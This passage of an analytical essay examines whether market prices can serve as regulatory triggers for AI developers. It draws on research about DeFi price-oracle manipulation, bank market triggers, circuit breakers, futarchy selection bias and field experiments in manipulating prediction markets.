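In September 2022 Ethereum, the blockchain on which most of these pools ran, switched from proof of work to proof of stake. Under proof of work, nobody could be sure who would add the next block. The network now picks from among validators, who put up ether as a deposit, and announces its choices at least six minutes ahead. A validator decides which transactions go into its block. A manipulator who controls several blocks in a row can therefore shut out countertraders long enough to get the false price into the average and recover most of the money.

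According to ChainSecurity, the cost of manipulating a TWAP comes almost entirely from losses to countertraders, so an attacker who can keep them out needs a lot of capital but loses very little of it. ChainSecurity estimated that a validator with 0.15% of all staked ether, worth about $35 million in August 2022, would get two blocks in a row every 62 days on average. The stake would earn its normal return in the meantime. Devcon's listing for the talk *Future-block MEV in Proof of Stake* describes Mackinga as an auditor at ChainSecurity, so the paper and the article should count as one analysis.

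Uniswap's version 3 is harder to attack in this way because it uses a geometric average. This multiplies the readings together and takes a root, so an extreme reading has much less influence. Adams and colleagues estimated what an attack would take under proof of stake, using the deposits held at midnight on 4 September 2022 in a large pool of USDC and ether with a 0.05% fee. The attack had to raise the 30-minute average by 20%, which they assumed would use up a lender's safety margin. At one block every 12 seconds, the average covers 150 readings.

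A manipulator who controls two consecutive blocks can falsify one of those readings. To lift the average by 20%, they would have to raise the price in that reading by about 72 trillion per cent, which would take about $710 billion. For most of the pools that Adams and colleagues examined, not enough tokens existed to do this.

With three consecutive blocks, the manipulator can falsify two readings. Each needs only about the square root of the distortion needed in the previous case, so the capital required drops to $978 million. Adams and colleagues still call this "prohibitively expensive", although they accept that it isn't entirely unfeasible.

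Both amounts are the capital a manipulator needs. According to the same analysis, a manipulator who controls the blocks loses only the pool's 0.05% fee on the way in and again on the way out, or about a thousandth of the money used. In the two-block case, the capital is so large that the fees would still exceed the yearly output of American Samoa. Anyone who put $978 million into the inequality as C would overstate the cost of attack about a thousandfold. In the three-block case, the pool is protected mainly because few people can both raise that much money and control the blocks.

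Adams and colleagues estimate that a validator with 1% of the market would be assigned three blocks in a row about once every five months. With 10%, it would happen 181 times a month. They say these figures understate the risk, because several short runs within the same half hour can have the same effect as a longer one. The largest staking service, Lido, had about 30% at the time. Adams and colleagues doubt that a validator of that size would take part, since an attack would destroy its customers' trust. That cost belongs in C, but they did not estimate it. Losing that trust would deter an established company more than an anonymous validator.

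### A pool with few countertraders

The ether pool is among the deepest. The best published analysis of a thin market is *Uniswap V3 TWAP* (Goldberg and Haimowitz, 2023), which the risk-analysis firm Chaos Labs prepared in close collaboration with the Uniswap Foundation. The report, which also advertises a Chaos Labs product, examines a pool that traded ether against a minor token, LOOKS, and held about $3.8 million in total.

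A version 3 pool can run out of one of its tokens because depositors offer their money only within price ranges they choose. After that, moving the price further takes almost no more money. Goldberg and Haimowitz therefore treat the roughly $5.9 million needed to empty the pool of LOOKS as the most capital a manipulator would need. Anyone who controls fewer than about 30 of the 144 blocks they count in half an hour would need this maximum. Someone who controlled all 144 would need about $1.4 million.

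They also calculated a case between these extremes. The largest known staking service controlled 31% of validators, and nobody had identified the owners of another 23%. If all of these secretly belonged to one party, it could expect to produce about 78 of the 144 blocks and would need about $2.7 million. But these blocks would be scattered. In their simulations, the chance that even this party would get 15 in a row was close to zero, so they use the $5.9 million figure for attacks that need an unbroken run.

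Goldberg and Haimowitz don't assume that countertraders would push the price back down in this pool. Automated traders were unlikely to keep a stock of LOOKS ready to sell, and Uniswap had only one other pool for the token, with very little in it. LOOKS holders might notice the high price and sell, but probably not within half an hour. With so few people trading against the manipulator, the manipulator would get back much of the capital, so the actual loss would be considerably smaller than any figure in the report.

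The direction of the push made a large difference. On another date, emptying the pool by driving the price of LOOKS up took $7.41 million, while driving it down took about $173,000, because depositors had put in roughly $3 million of LOOKS and only $101,000 of ether. The pool's total value is therefore a poor guide to its safety. For a trigger that fires when a price falls, a pool like this would make a false alarm far cheaper to cause than a missed alarm. The constant-product formula doesn't capture this asymmetry, because it makes the loss equal in both directions.

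A lender can refuse such a token, but if it wants to accept one, it may not find a more reliable price. *ACon²* (2022) observes that the operators of Chainlink, the network that collects prices from many exchanges, had little interest in covering minor coins. Markets on narrow questions about AI may also have only one thinly traded source of prices and nothing to check it against.

### Depth that belongs to somebody else

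The inequality has to hold at the moment of an attack, and the people who rely on a pool's price usually don't own the money in it. Wonderland points out that lenders cannot know whether deposits will stay in the pool. The depositors have no duty to the lender, and it is most natural for them to withdraw when prices are moving violently. Hernando-Veciana adds that prices are cheaper to distort when trading is light, and a manipulator can wait for that.

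Adams and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They calculated, for each week from September 2021 to September 2022, the capital needed for a two-block attack. The amount generally rose, and did not fall much in the volatile month of July 2022. Deposits near the current price thinned that month, but those spread over a very wide range stayed in the pool.

This is reassuring for the attack they were studying, in which the price has to move so far that the wide deposits provide most of the resistance. It is less reassuring for a trigger that responds to the spot price, or to a modest push that lasts for most of the window, because those depend on the deposits near the current price, which are the ones that shrank. One pool in one bad month is also limited evidence, especially since that pool is among the largest.

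Small changes in the wide deposits produce huge changes in the estimates. At the outermost price the two-block attack would have to reach, a manipulator would have had to hand over 45,138 ether to get past deposits that had cost about $70 to place. Adams and colleagues calculated that a single additional deposit of about $1.24 million, spread widely, would increase the capital needed for a two-block attack by around $360 billion. They recommend such deposits as the best protection available without changing Uniswap's code. But whoever makes a deposit can also withdraw it, which would remove the additional $360 billion requirement.

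Estimates like these go out of date quickly. In Goldberg and Haimowitz's report, the capital needed to empty the pool of LOOKS appears as $5.9 million, $7.41 million and $7.67 million, depending on when they checked. Chaos Labs built a website in response that recalculates the figures continuously. A regulator that relied on a price would need something similar, and a plan for what to do when the estimated cost of moving the price fell too low. It could switch the trigger off, but that would help a manipulator who wanted to prevent an alarm.

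Practice has changed since 2022, partly because of the analyses of proof of stake. According to *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the lending program Euler moved several of its markets from pool averages to Chainlink's feeds because of the higher risk of manipulation. The safety of those markets then depended on the cost of moving prices on many exchanges, and on what it would take to corrupt Chainlink's operators, rather than on the cost of moving the price in one pool.

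Theory has advanced more slowly. Müller and colleagues give formulas for the loss from moving a price once. When the signal is an average, the inequality depends on the cost of keeping the price wrong over many blocks. Müller and colleagues define that cost, as well as the gain in particular lending programs, but leave good estimates of both to future work. Four years after Mackinga and colleagues' paper, C(r, τ) still has no general formula.

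### A gain that nobody can add up

Most of these studies concentrate on C, since the deposits in a pool are public. UMA also tries to measure B, more explicitly than most. Its oracle reports facts, such as who won an election, and when somebody disputes a report, the holders of UMA's token vote on it. UMA takes C to be the price of 51% of the tokens used in voting. Each contract that uses the oracle calculates the most that someone in full control of the vote could extract from that contract, and UMA adds up these amounts to get B. For C to exceed B, the voting tokens must be worth more than about twice B.

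To maintain the inequality, UMA charges the contracts fees and uses the money to buy and destroy tokens, which is meant to raise the price of the rest. According to its documentation, token holders have to monitor both sides of the inequality by hand and set the fees accordingly. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) reports that 98.6% of requests to the oracle go undisputed. That is good evidence that the system works under ordinary conditions, but most requests may have obvious answers or too little money at stake to attract an attack.

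UMA's C has the same flaw as the $978 million. The price of 51% of the tokens is capital, and the buyer still owns the tokens after the vote. The buyer loses that money only to the extent that a corrupt result destroys the tokens' value. Such a loss seems likely, because a voting token for an oracle nobody trusts isn't worth much, but the buyer might reduce it by selling some tokens before the price drops or betting on the drop.

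UMA acknowledges that someone could also bribe token holders to vote for a false answer, which could bring C below B even if buying a majority of the tokens would cost far more. Market prices have the same weakness wherever a manipulator can pay someone for help instead of trading, as in Mackinga and colleagues' case of collusion with a block producer.

The estimate of B is weaker still. UMA counts only contracts that have registered with it and relies on each to calculate its own figure correctly. But anyone can write a contract that depends on a published price or result without telling UMA, or make a private bet on the outcome, and neither will appear in the total. As more people rely on a signal, B rises, and the people responsible for the signal's security may not find out.

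Goldberg and Haimowitz advise lenders to cap any position that could earn a manipulator more than an attack would cost. This is sensible for lenders, who decide how much to lend and so can keep B below even a pessimistic estimate of C. A regulator with a price trigger for AI could limit how much people bet in the market itself, but not what a developer would gain by avoiding a pause.

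## The case that acting on a price changes what it says

A price can mislead a regulator even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Traders pay for what they expect to happen, including what they expect the regulator to do. If they expect a rescue or an inspection to fix a problem, the price will reflect the fix as well as the problem, and a regulator who waits for the price to show trouble may wait too long.

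### Help that hides the need for it

Economists studied this effect in banks because many had urged bank supervisors to learn from the prices of banks' shares and bonds. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009), Bond, Goldstein and Prescott study a regulator who can't directly observe a bank's health and tries to infer it from the share price. Help makes a weak bank more valuable but costs the regulator something, so the regulator wants to help only banks in real trouble.

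Suppose a bank's shares are worth $90 if the bank is sound and $60 if it is weak and gets no help. Help would add $30 to a weak bank's shares. Traders know which kind of bank it is, but the regulator doesn't. If traders expect the regulator to help a weak bank, they will pay $90 for its shares, the same as for a sound bank's, so the regulator can't tell from the price whether to act. If the regulator decides to do nothing at $90, a weak bank's shares drop to $60. That price reveals that the bank is weak, so the regulator helps, and the shares are worth $90 after all. As a result, no price for a weak bank's shares is consistent with both what traders expect and what the regulator then does.

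These numbers make the two prices match exactly, but the problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Real banks come in every degree of health, so if help adds noticeably to a bank's value, some bank that needs it will have the same price as one that doesn't.

In Bond and colleagues' model, the regulator can escape by knowing something already. The price narrows the possibilities to $60 and $90, and a bank examiner's own estimate can decide between them, provided that it is never wrong by as much as $15. In general, the regulator needs

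κ < T / 2

where κ is the largest possible error in the regulator's own estimate and T is how much help adds to the value of a bank on the borderline of needing it. Just inside this limit, the regulator may still end up helping too many banks. Once the error is large enough, no stable price exists, which Bond and colleagues interpret as dealers refusing to trade. This is awkward for the case for market triggers in AI, since Abaluck and others want forecasts precisely because existing tests may miss the danger. A regulator with poor tests may also be unable to interpret the price.

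The accident contract described earlier triggers an inspection if its price rises above 20 cents. A dangerous developer might have a 30% chance of an accident, which an inspection would cut to 10%. A price of 30 cents would trigger an inspection, making the contract worth only 10 cents, but a price of 10 cents wouldn't trigger one, so the contract would be worth 30 cents again. The price would probably hover around 20 cents while traders guessed whether the inspection would happen, which would make a dangerous developer look only moderately risky.

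The effect of acting on a price depends largely on which price the regulator watches. A pause would hurt a developer's profits and so push its share price down further. Bond and colleagues find that this kind of action doesn't confuse a regulator who uses judgement, because worse firms always have lower prices. But a developer's share price depends on many things besides safety.

Acting on prices can also discourage people from looking for information. Someone who discovers a hidden danger could buy accident contracts at 10 cents, expecting them to be worth 30. If the purchases set off an inspection, the danger shrinks and so does the profit. Bond and Goldstein's *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (2009) models a government whose use of prices weakens speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. This weakens Hanson and Oprea's argument that a manipulator's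 money attracts informed traders, because those traders may not make the profit they expected.

Bond and colleagues suggest several solutions, including watching several securities at once, publishing what the regulator knows, and creating a second market on whether the regulator will act. In the bank example, a contract in that second market would trade near $1 for the weak bank and near zero for the sound one, so the regulator could use the two prices together to tell whether a bank is weak or sound.

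### Triggers with two possible prices, or none

A mechanical trigger acts without anyone judging what the price means, and this causes trouble even when the action and the price move in the same direction. After the 2008 financial crisis, several economists proposed that banks issue contingent capital, which is debt that turns into shares when the bank's share price falls to a set level. The bank would owe less just when it was weakest. Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, found that such a trigger might leave the bank's shares with more than one possible price, or none.

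In their example, a bank has one share and owes $90 on ordinary bonds and $10 on the convertible debt, which converts if the share price is $5 or less. If the debt doesn't convert, the share is worth what is left after the bank pays $100. If it does convert, the old and new shares split what is left after the bank pays $90.

| New shares on conversion | Bank's assets | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Prices that fit the rule |
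| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $106 | $6 | $4 | Both |
| 1 | $104 | $4 | $7 | Neither |
| 2 | $106 | $6 | $5.33 | Only $6 |

With three new shares, traders will pay $6 if they expect no conversion and $4 if they expect one. The first price is above the $5 trigger and the second is below it, so whichever outcome traders expect will happen. With one new share, a price of $4 forces a conversion that lifts the price to $7, which is above the trigger, so the debt shouldn't have converted. Two new shares remove the ambiguity, because at the trigger price they are worth exactly the $10 of debt they replace. Before the debt falls due, however, its market value keeps changing, so no fixed number of new shares will always match it at the trigger price.

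A rule that paused an AI developer whenever its share price fell to $90 could have the same flaw. If the shares are worth $100 without a pause and $80 with one, either price is consistent with the rule, and a rumour of a pause could lower the price enough to trigger one.

People with money at stake will also fight over the price. Sundaresan and Wang mention options from 1994 and 1995 that paid out if certain Venezuelan bonds rose to a set level. The fund that owned the options bought bonds to push the price up, while the investment bank that had sold the options tried to hold it down. At the height of the struggle, about 20% of the outstanding bonds changed hands, and the price rose by 10%.

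Part of the theory was wrong. In the published version of their paper, *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015), Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a unique price was possible only if nobody expected conversion to shift value between shareholders and debt holders. That would have ruled out using conversion to punish a bank's managers. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in the proof, which they describe in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*. In their model, where trading is continuous and the bank's value never jumps, the restriction has to hold only at the moment of conversion, and a unique price can exist even if conversion hurts shareholders. Traders mark the shares down as the trigger approaches, so expecting conversion and not expecting it no longer lead to different prices.

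The correction doesn't help when the action pushes the price back across the trigger, as it does with one new share or with the accident contract. It is also less reassuring for a thinly traded market on AI incidents, where news may arrive all at once.

Real traders don't behave exactly as either model assumes, so laboratory evidence is useful. In *Contingent Capital*, Prescott (2011) summarises experiments run with Douglas Davis and Oleg Korenok, in which people traded an asset whose value changed if its price crossed a trigger. Prices strayed from the asset's true value, and the trigger often fired when it shouldn't have, more than half the time for some true values. When conversion hurt shareholders, the errors were concentrated just above the trigger, which Prescott thinks may be tolerable.

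Prescott also describes a rule under which the response grows gradually as the price falls, so that weaker banks still have lower prices. An AI regulator could similarly require more audits as the price of an accident contract rose, rather than order a full inspection once the price reached a set level. The response would have to be mild enough that contracts on more dangerous developers still had higher prices.

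### Four days of trading halts in China

From 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% in a day, and until the next day if it moved 7%. Both halts took effect on the first day and again on 7 January, when the index reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed from the first halt, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended*. The market had been open for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

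China's securities regulator admitted that the trading halts had amplified volatility, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland. A spokesman quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) denied that the halts were the main cause of the slump. Analysts told Fortune that the two thresholds for halting trading were too low and too close together.

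Anyone who might need to sell today has a reason to sell before a halt makes that impossible. If enough people do so, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, looked for it in more than 30 million observations of individual Chinese shares around the four halts. Prices tended to fall further as the market neared a limit, even after they controlled for the usual tendency of falling prices to keep falling. The effect was larger before the day-long halt than before the 15-minute one, as the theory would predict, because being unable to sell for longer is worse. Risky and thinly traded shares were affected most.

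*The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market* (Li, Hou and Zhang, 2021) also found a downward magnet effect, both in individual shares and in the index. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) found one too. China also limits how far each share can rise in a day, and a few shares were climbing towards that limit even as the market crashed. On one of its measures, the paper found that the upper limit's magnet effect was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a halt.

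All three analyses rely on the same two days of panic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might otherwise be. Other evidence offers some support. In 2015, before the rule existed, 5% moves in the index showed no particular tendency to continue to 7%. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility and trading both rise sharply as a halt approaches, and reports market data that support it.

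The spacing of the levels probably matters. The US rule leaves six percentage points between its first two halts, and in March 2020 the S&P 500 never fell far enough to set off the second. With AI, the rush might spread beyond trading. A developer that saw a price approaching the level for a pause would have a reason to release its model early, which could increase the danger the trigger was meant to limit.

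### Why a price given approval doesn't measure the effect of approval

One way to keep the regulator's response out of the price is to ask traders what would happen without it. An accident contract could be void if the regulator stepped in, so that its price reflected only cases without intervention. A second contract could cover the cases in which the regulator acted. Decision markets use the difference between two such prices to estimate the effect of acting, but that estimate can be badly wrong.

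Suppose that 20% of new AI models are dangerous, and that a pause halves every model's chance of an accident, from 30% to 15% for the dangerous ones and from 2% to 1% for the rest. The regulator has some evidence of its own, and pauses 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. Two-thirds of the paused models are then dangerous. A contract that pays $1 if a paused model has an accident is therefore worth about 10 cents, and the same contract for a model that isn't paused is worth about 3.5 cents. Someone who took the difference in price to be the effect of a pause would conclude that pauses triple the risk, although they halve it.

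The traders' contracts pay according to what happens after a pause, whatever caused the pause, so the traders are correct to set a price that reflects the correlation between pauses and what follows them. Hanson calls this decision selection bias and has argued that it is rare when the market itself makes the decision, because no official is then acting on private information.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026), a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that the bias survives even then. It considers organisations that use pass and fail markets, as MetaDAO does. In its example, someone proposes a $600,000 marketing campaign. There is a 20% chance that the campaign will include a promotion with a major exchange, in which case it is worth $1.2 million to the token's holders. Otherwise it is worth $100,000. The expected result is

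20% × $1,200,000 + 80% × $100,000 − $600,000 = −$280,000

Each $300,000 of value moves the token's price by 1%, and a proposal needs a pass price at least 2% above the fail price. If the organisation were certain to approve the campaign, pass tokens would trade at about 0.991 and fail tokens at 1.00, well short of that requirement. But trades in pass tokens count only if the proposal passes, which is more likely if traders learn in the meantime that the promotion is going ahead. In that case the campaign gains $600,000, so a pass token is worth 1.02, just enough to meet the requirement.

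The post's author admits that this example is simplified. A bias that helps a proposal pass will also let it pass in some of the unlucky cases, which lowers the price again. With these figures, even one unlucky approval in a hundred would leave the price below the hurdle. If only the lucky cases pass, the holders gain $600,000 each time and have little reason to object. The example therefore shows that the price measures something other than the expected value of approving the proposal, but it is less convincing as an illustration of how the organisation could lose money.

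The bias does more harm when approval is evidence about something other than the proposal. For example, an organisation's token might be worth 1.10 if business is good and 0.90 if it is bad, with equal chances. A lavish conference would reduce either value by 0.02. Traders believe that such conferences are approved 80% of the time when business is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. Pass tokens are then worth 1.04 and fail tokens 0.94, so the conference is easily approved even though it loses money either way. A trader who knows the conference is wasteful can't profit by selling pass tokens at 1.04, because that is what they will be worth on average.

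A threat can also make a bad proposal win even when prices are accurate. In another of the post's examples, a firm asks for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its support if refused. The threat lowers the fail price to 0.965, so a pass price of 0.99 is high enough for the proposal to pass. An AI developer that threatened to move abroad could have a similar effect on a market used to judge regulations by national income.

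### An objection, and a remedy that uses chance

One reader of *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* thought the danger was more theoretical than practical. Some proposals simply take money from an organisation, such as a $1 million payment for consulting work it doesn't need. The reader argued that traders would mark down the pass tokens for such a proposal by much more than the payment, because an organisation that approves one will probably approve others. The reader cited a real request for an overpaid job that might have cost an organisation 1% or 2% of its value, and would have valued the token 5% to 10% lower if the request had passed.

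The author replied that if approval only reveals an existing weakness, this protection is itself a product of selection bias. An organisation that wants to keep the protection must therefore keep the bias, which other proposers can exploit. The author also pointed out that many holders value a token well above its market price and might not sell even after such a markdown. The reply seems logically sound, but neither side offered data on what traders do when such a proposal comes up.

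The author proposes removing the bias by having the organisation sometimes decide at random, an idea credited to the blogger Dynomight. In a large share of cases, the organisation would cancel all the trades and follow the market's recommendation. In the rest, the trades would stand and chance would decide whether the proposal went ahead. Traders could then make or lose money only when approval revealed no new information, so they would have to price the proposal's actual effect. Medical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason.

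The remedy makes the price much cheaper to manipulate. In the consulting example, a proposer might overpay by $400,000 for pass tokens to win the $1 million. Under the usual rule, the proposer loses that $400,000 whenever the proposal passes. If one case in ten is instead decided by a coin toss, the proposer loses the money only when the case is one of those and the toss favours the proposal. The chance of that is 5%, so the expected loss is $20,000. Informed traders' expected profits shrink in the same proportion, although their money is tied up for just as long. Using the coin toss more often would restore some of these incentives but make more of the organisation's decisions random.

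The author doesn't think randomising is enough and also wants human reviewers to screen proposals. An AI regulator would have difficulty using randomisation at all. It could easily defend random inspections, since tax authorities already audit some people at random, but it would find it much harder to explain why it had left a developer alone on a coin toss when the market rated the developer's model as dangerous.

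### Bets that nobody can collect

A market could not forecast human extinction even if we had a perfect way to separate cause from correlation. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity dies out this year. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% has no reason to buy it even at one cent, because they would lose the cent if humanity survived and be unable to collect if it didn't. Anyone who sells the contract keeps the money in every case where people are alive to use it. The price will therefore stay near zero whatever traders believe.

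Smaller disasters distort prices too, to the extent that they change what money is worth. Let p be the true chance of the event and m the value of a dollar after it, compared with a dollar if it doesn't happen. For traders who care only about the average value of what they end up with,

price / (1 − price) = m · p / (1 − p)

If a disaster has a 20% chance of happening and would halve the value of money, a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at about 11 cents. A disaster that leaves people poor but still able to buy things can push the price above the probability, because a dollar then matters more and people will overpay for the contract as insurance. A regulator could correct for either distortion with a good estimate of m, the value of a dollar after the disaster relative to its value without one. But in the case of extinction, m is zero, so the price is zero at every probability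 below 1.

Two people can still bet on extinction privately. The optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if everybody survives. This is a loan, and its terms depend on how much the optimist trusts the pessimist to repay. An exchange would normally demand collateral, which the pessimist couldn't spend, so the bet would be pointless for them. Bond yields might reflect some of the fear of extinction, since people who don't expect to survive have less reason to save. But yields also rise when people expect AI to make them richer. A trader who correctly foresees extinction can benefit from the bond market only by spending the money before it happens.

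Markets can instead cover nearer and smaller events, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage, or a new model failing a safety test. These contracts pay out while money still matters. If the events are frequent enough, their outcomes also show how well traders forecast them. A contract could also settle on the opinion of a trusted panel, such as whether, by next June, the panel will put the risk of catastrophe above 5%. The price would then be a forecast of the panel's view, so it could be no better a guide to the danger than the panel itself.

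Somebody still has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is with and without the substitute event. Suppose a market puts the chance of a serious incident at 10%. If experts think the chance of catastrophe is 5% after such an incident and 0.2% without one, the overall risk is about 0.7%. If they raise the 5% to 20%, the overall risk rises to about 2.2%, although the market price hasn't changed. Traders can't profit from correcting the experts' figure, because nobody could collect on a bet about the catastrophe.

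A substitute event does not help against a danger that arrives without warning. The event may also be small enough for a trader to cause on purpose, in which case a contract bought at 2 cents would return 50 times its price. A developer that wants to avoid the trigger only has to prevent the event that the contract names, and it may be able to do so without making its models safer.

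## Do other traders correct a manipulated price?

Robin Hanson's defence of market prices relies on other traders noticing a wrong price and betting against it. People who protect crypto price feeds also rely on such traders, but doubt that they will always have enough time and money to correct a price. Economists have tested this correction by moving prices themselves and recording what happened.

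Wolfers and Zitzewitz reviewed the evidence in 2004 and concluded that attempts at manipulation had little effect on prices after a short transition. Later evidence is more mixed. Much of the variation seems to depend on whether the other traders already have a good idea of the right price.

### Distortions that soon disappeared

The best-known early test took place at racetracks, where bets on a race go into a common pool that the winners share. A horse's odds shorten as more people back it. In a study published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on particular horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes, according to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025).

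Cancelling a bet takes its money out of the pool, so the odds would have moved back even if no other bettor had reacted. Camerer's test is therefore good evidence that a false signal attracted little lasting support, but it can't show whether bettors would have corrected the odds if the money had stayed. Horse races are also frequent, so regular bettors may broadly agree on what a horse's odds should be, and Rasooly and Rozzi think this agreement makes the odds harder to manipulate.

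In 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported a laboratory test in which some traders had a financial reason to distort the price. The price was as accurate as it was without these manipulators, because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. To do this, traders need some idea of which way the manipulators are pushing the price. Laboratory markets also differ greatly from real ones, as the traders are usually students betting on something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn. Researchers can rarely run more than a handful of these markets.

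Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied betting on real elections in a 2006 paper that combined a century of records with an experiment. Americans bet heavily on presidential elections in the early 20th century, and newspapers reported the odds. When Charles Evans Hughes led Woodrow Wilson in the New York betting in 1916, Democrats claimed that the market was rigged. Records like these show that people often tried to move the odds, or accused others of it. They are less useful for judging whether the attempts worked, because nobody knows what the odds would have been without them.

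The experiment avoided this problem, but Rhode and Strumpf placed only 15 bets, in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election at the Iowa Electronic Markets. They also found a trader who repeatedly placed very large orders for one candidate. Each attempt moved the price briefly before other traders reversed it, and the trader lost money, according to *When Predictions Become News*, a newsletter essay whose writer discloses consulting income from an investor in the exchange Kalshi. Fifteen bets are enough to show that a price usually recovers, but too few to rule out a small effect that lasts for weeks.

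The Iowa exchange also limited how much each person could bet. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with such limits, typically between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars per market. In October 2024, Kalshi advertised that individuals could trade up to $7 million per contract and investment firms up to $100 million. The old limits restricted both manipulators and the traders who correct prices, so it isn't obvious which group gains more from raising them.

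A limit on each trader also does little against a large group. Before Berlin's state election in 1999, the local headquarters of the Free Democratic Party emailed its members asking them to buy the party's contracts, which were trading at 4.23%. A newspaper published the price every day, and the headquarters told members that many citizens mistook it for an opinion poll result.

### Laboratory markets that went wrong

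In 2013, Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and David Porter reported an experiment in which manipulators who had plenty of money and cared only about moving the price could stop a market from combining the traders' information. The price then misled people who based forecasts on it. Porter had also worked on the favourable 2006 experiment, so the conflicting results did not come from rival groups of researchers. The later result fits Hanson's concession that the traders who bet against a manipulator must have enough money.

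In an experiment that Lawrence Choo, Todd Kaplan and Ro'i Zultan published in 2022, participants made decisions with the help of a market that someone might be manipulating. They relied too little on the information in the price. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

An official who could override a market trigger might make the same mistake and dismiss a genuine alarm. A developer facing a pause could encourage this without spending anything on trades, by claiming that the price was rigged, as the Democrats did in 1916. Such a claim would not affect a fully automatic trigger, but a price that really was rigged would still set it off.

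### Pushing 817 prices by five points

Rasooly and Rozzi ran the first large field experiment on this question. They used Manifold, the site that hosted Geodesic's markets for choosing research projects, because it had thousands of markets open at once. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in the second they bought "no" shares until it fell by five, and they left the third alone. They recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

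Randomisation solves the problem with the historical records. Real news about the events should affect all three groups alike, so any lasting difference between their average prices must come from the trades. The gap between the "yes" and "no" groups was ten points at the start, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders undid about a quarter of the push in the first week and only 44% in two months.

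By then, 46 of the markets had resolved, so their prices no longer depended on old trades. In the 771 markets still open, the gap was 5.9 points. The standard error implies a range of 3.6 to 8.1 points, so other traders might have undone anything from a fifth to nearly two-thirds of the push. But it is very unlikely that the push had no lasting effect.

The averaging that protects many crypto prices would not remove a distortion that lasts two months. If a five-point error barely changed from one day to the next, almost all of it would remain even in MetaDAO's three-day average.

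Some markets resisted better than others. The table gives the share of the push that other traders had undone after a week.

| Feature of the market | Markets with the feature | Other markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some trading in the 24 hours before the push | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
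| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. The differences for Metaculus, traders and comments are significant at 10%, and the one for total volume isn't significant at either level. These features weren't assigned at random, so a question on Metaculus might resist manipulation because it is well known, not because Metaculus gives a second estimate. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), other people had undone only 37% of the push after a week.

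### Why the correction stops partway

Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted this pattern with a model in which traders disagree, dislike risk and have limited money. In their basic simulation, 11 traders have 100 units of money each, and their estimates of the event's probability are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They trade against an automated market maker that holds 1,000 "yes" shares and 1,000 "no" shares, which gives a price of 50%. An outsider then buys enough "yes" shares to raise the price to 55%. The traders respond by selling "yes" shares or buying "no" shares, but on average the price stops falling after losing about 40% of the increase.

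With the constant-product formula, that push takes about 106 units of capital, nearly a tenth of the 1,100 units the other traders hold in total. If the event's true chance is 50%, the outsider expects to lose only about 5 of the 106. The other traders could reverse the whole push, but each would have to take on more risk than the change in price justifies. No single trader knows that 50% is correct, and the price returns to the average opinion only if traders bet enough to move it back.

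Traders may also change their minds because of the push. In the model, they can revise their estimates as follows:

new estimate = λ · price + (1 − λ) · old estimate

Here λ is the weight a trader gives to the market price. A trader with λ = 0.4 who thought the chance was 50% will move to 52% on seeing a price of 55%, and will then have less reason to sell. If λ is 1 for every trader, nobody pushes the price back. Correction is stronger with more traders, and stronger still if their estimates agreed before they saw the price.

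This would explain why prices at the racetrack and on the Iowa market recovered much better than those on Manifold. Bettors at a racetrack see many similar races, and anyone trading on a presidential election can look at polls. A Manifold user often has little except the price to go by, and an extra five points looks plausible. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effect of a much larger push would have persisted less because people would have found the new price harder to believe.

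### Was it because the money wasn't real?

People on Manifold traded with mana, a currency they could buy but not sell, which is the obvious objection to the Manifold result. But at the time they could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity, and this was a stronger incentive than it sounds. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation value of mana by 90% after a grace period at the old rate, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold within a week. Manifold's prices were also well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 40% happened about 40% of the time.

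In September 2024, Manifold announced a second set of markets, which used a currency that users could redeem for about a dollar a unit. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment on 110 of these markets. They pushed prices by four points instead of five because their first paper was already circulating, and traders might have recognised a series of five-point moves. The average trade cost $15.72 and the largest $175. Prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on every recorded day.

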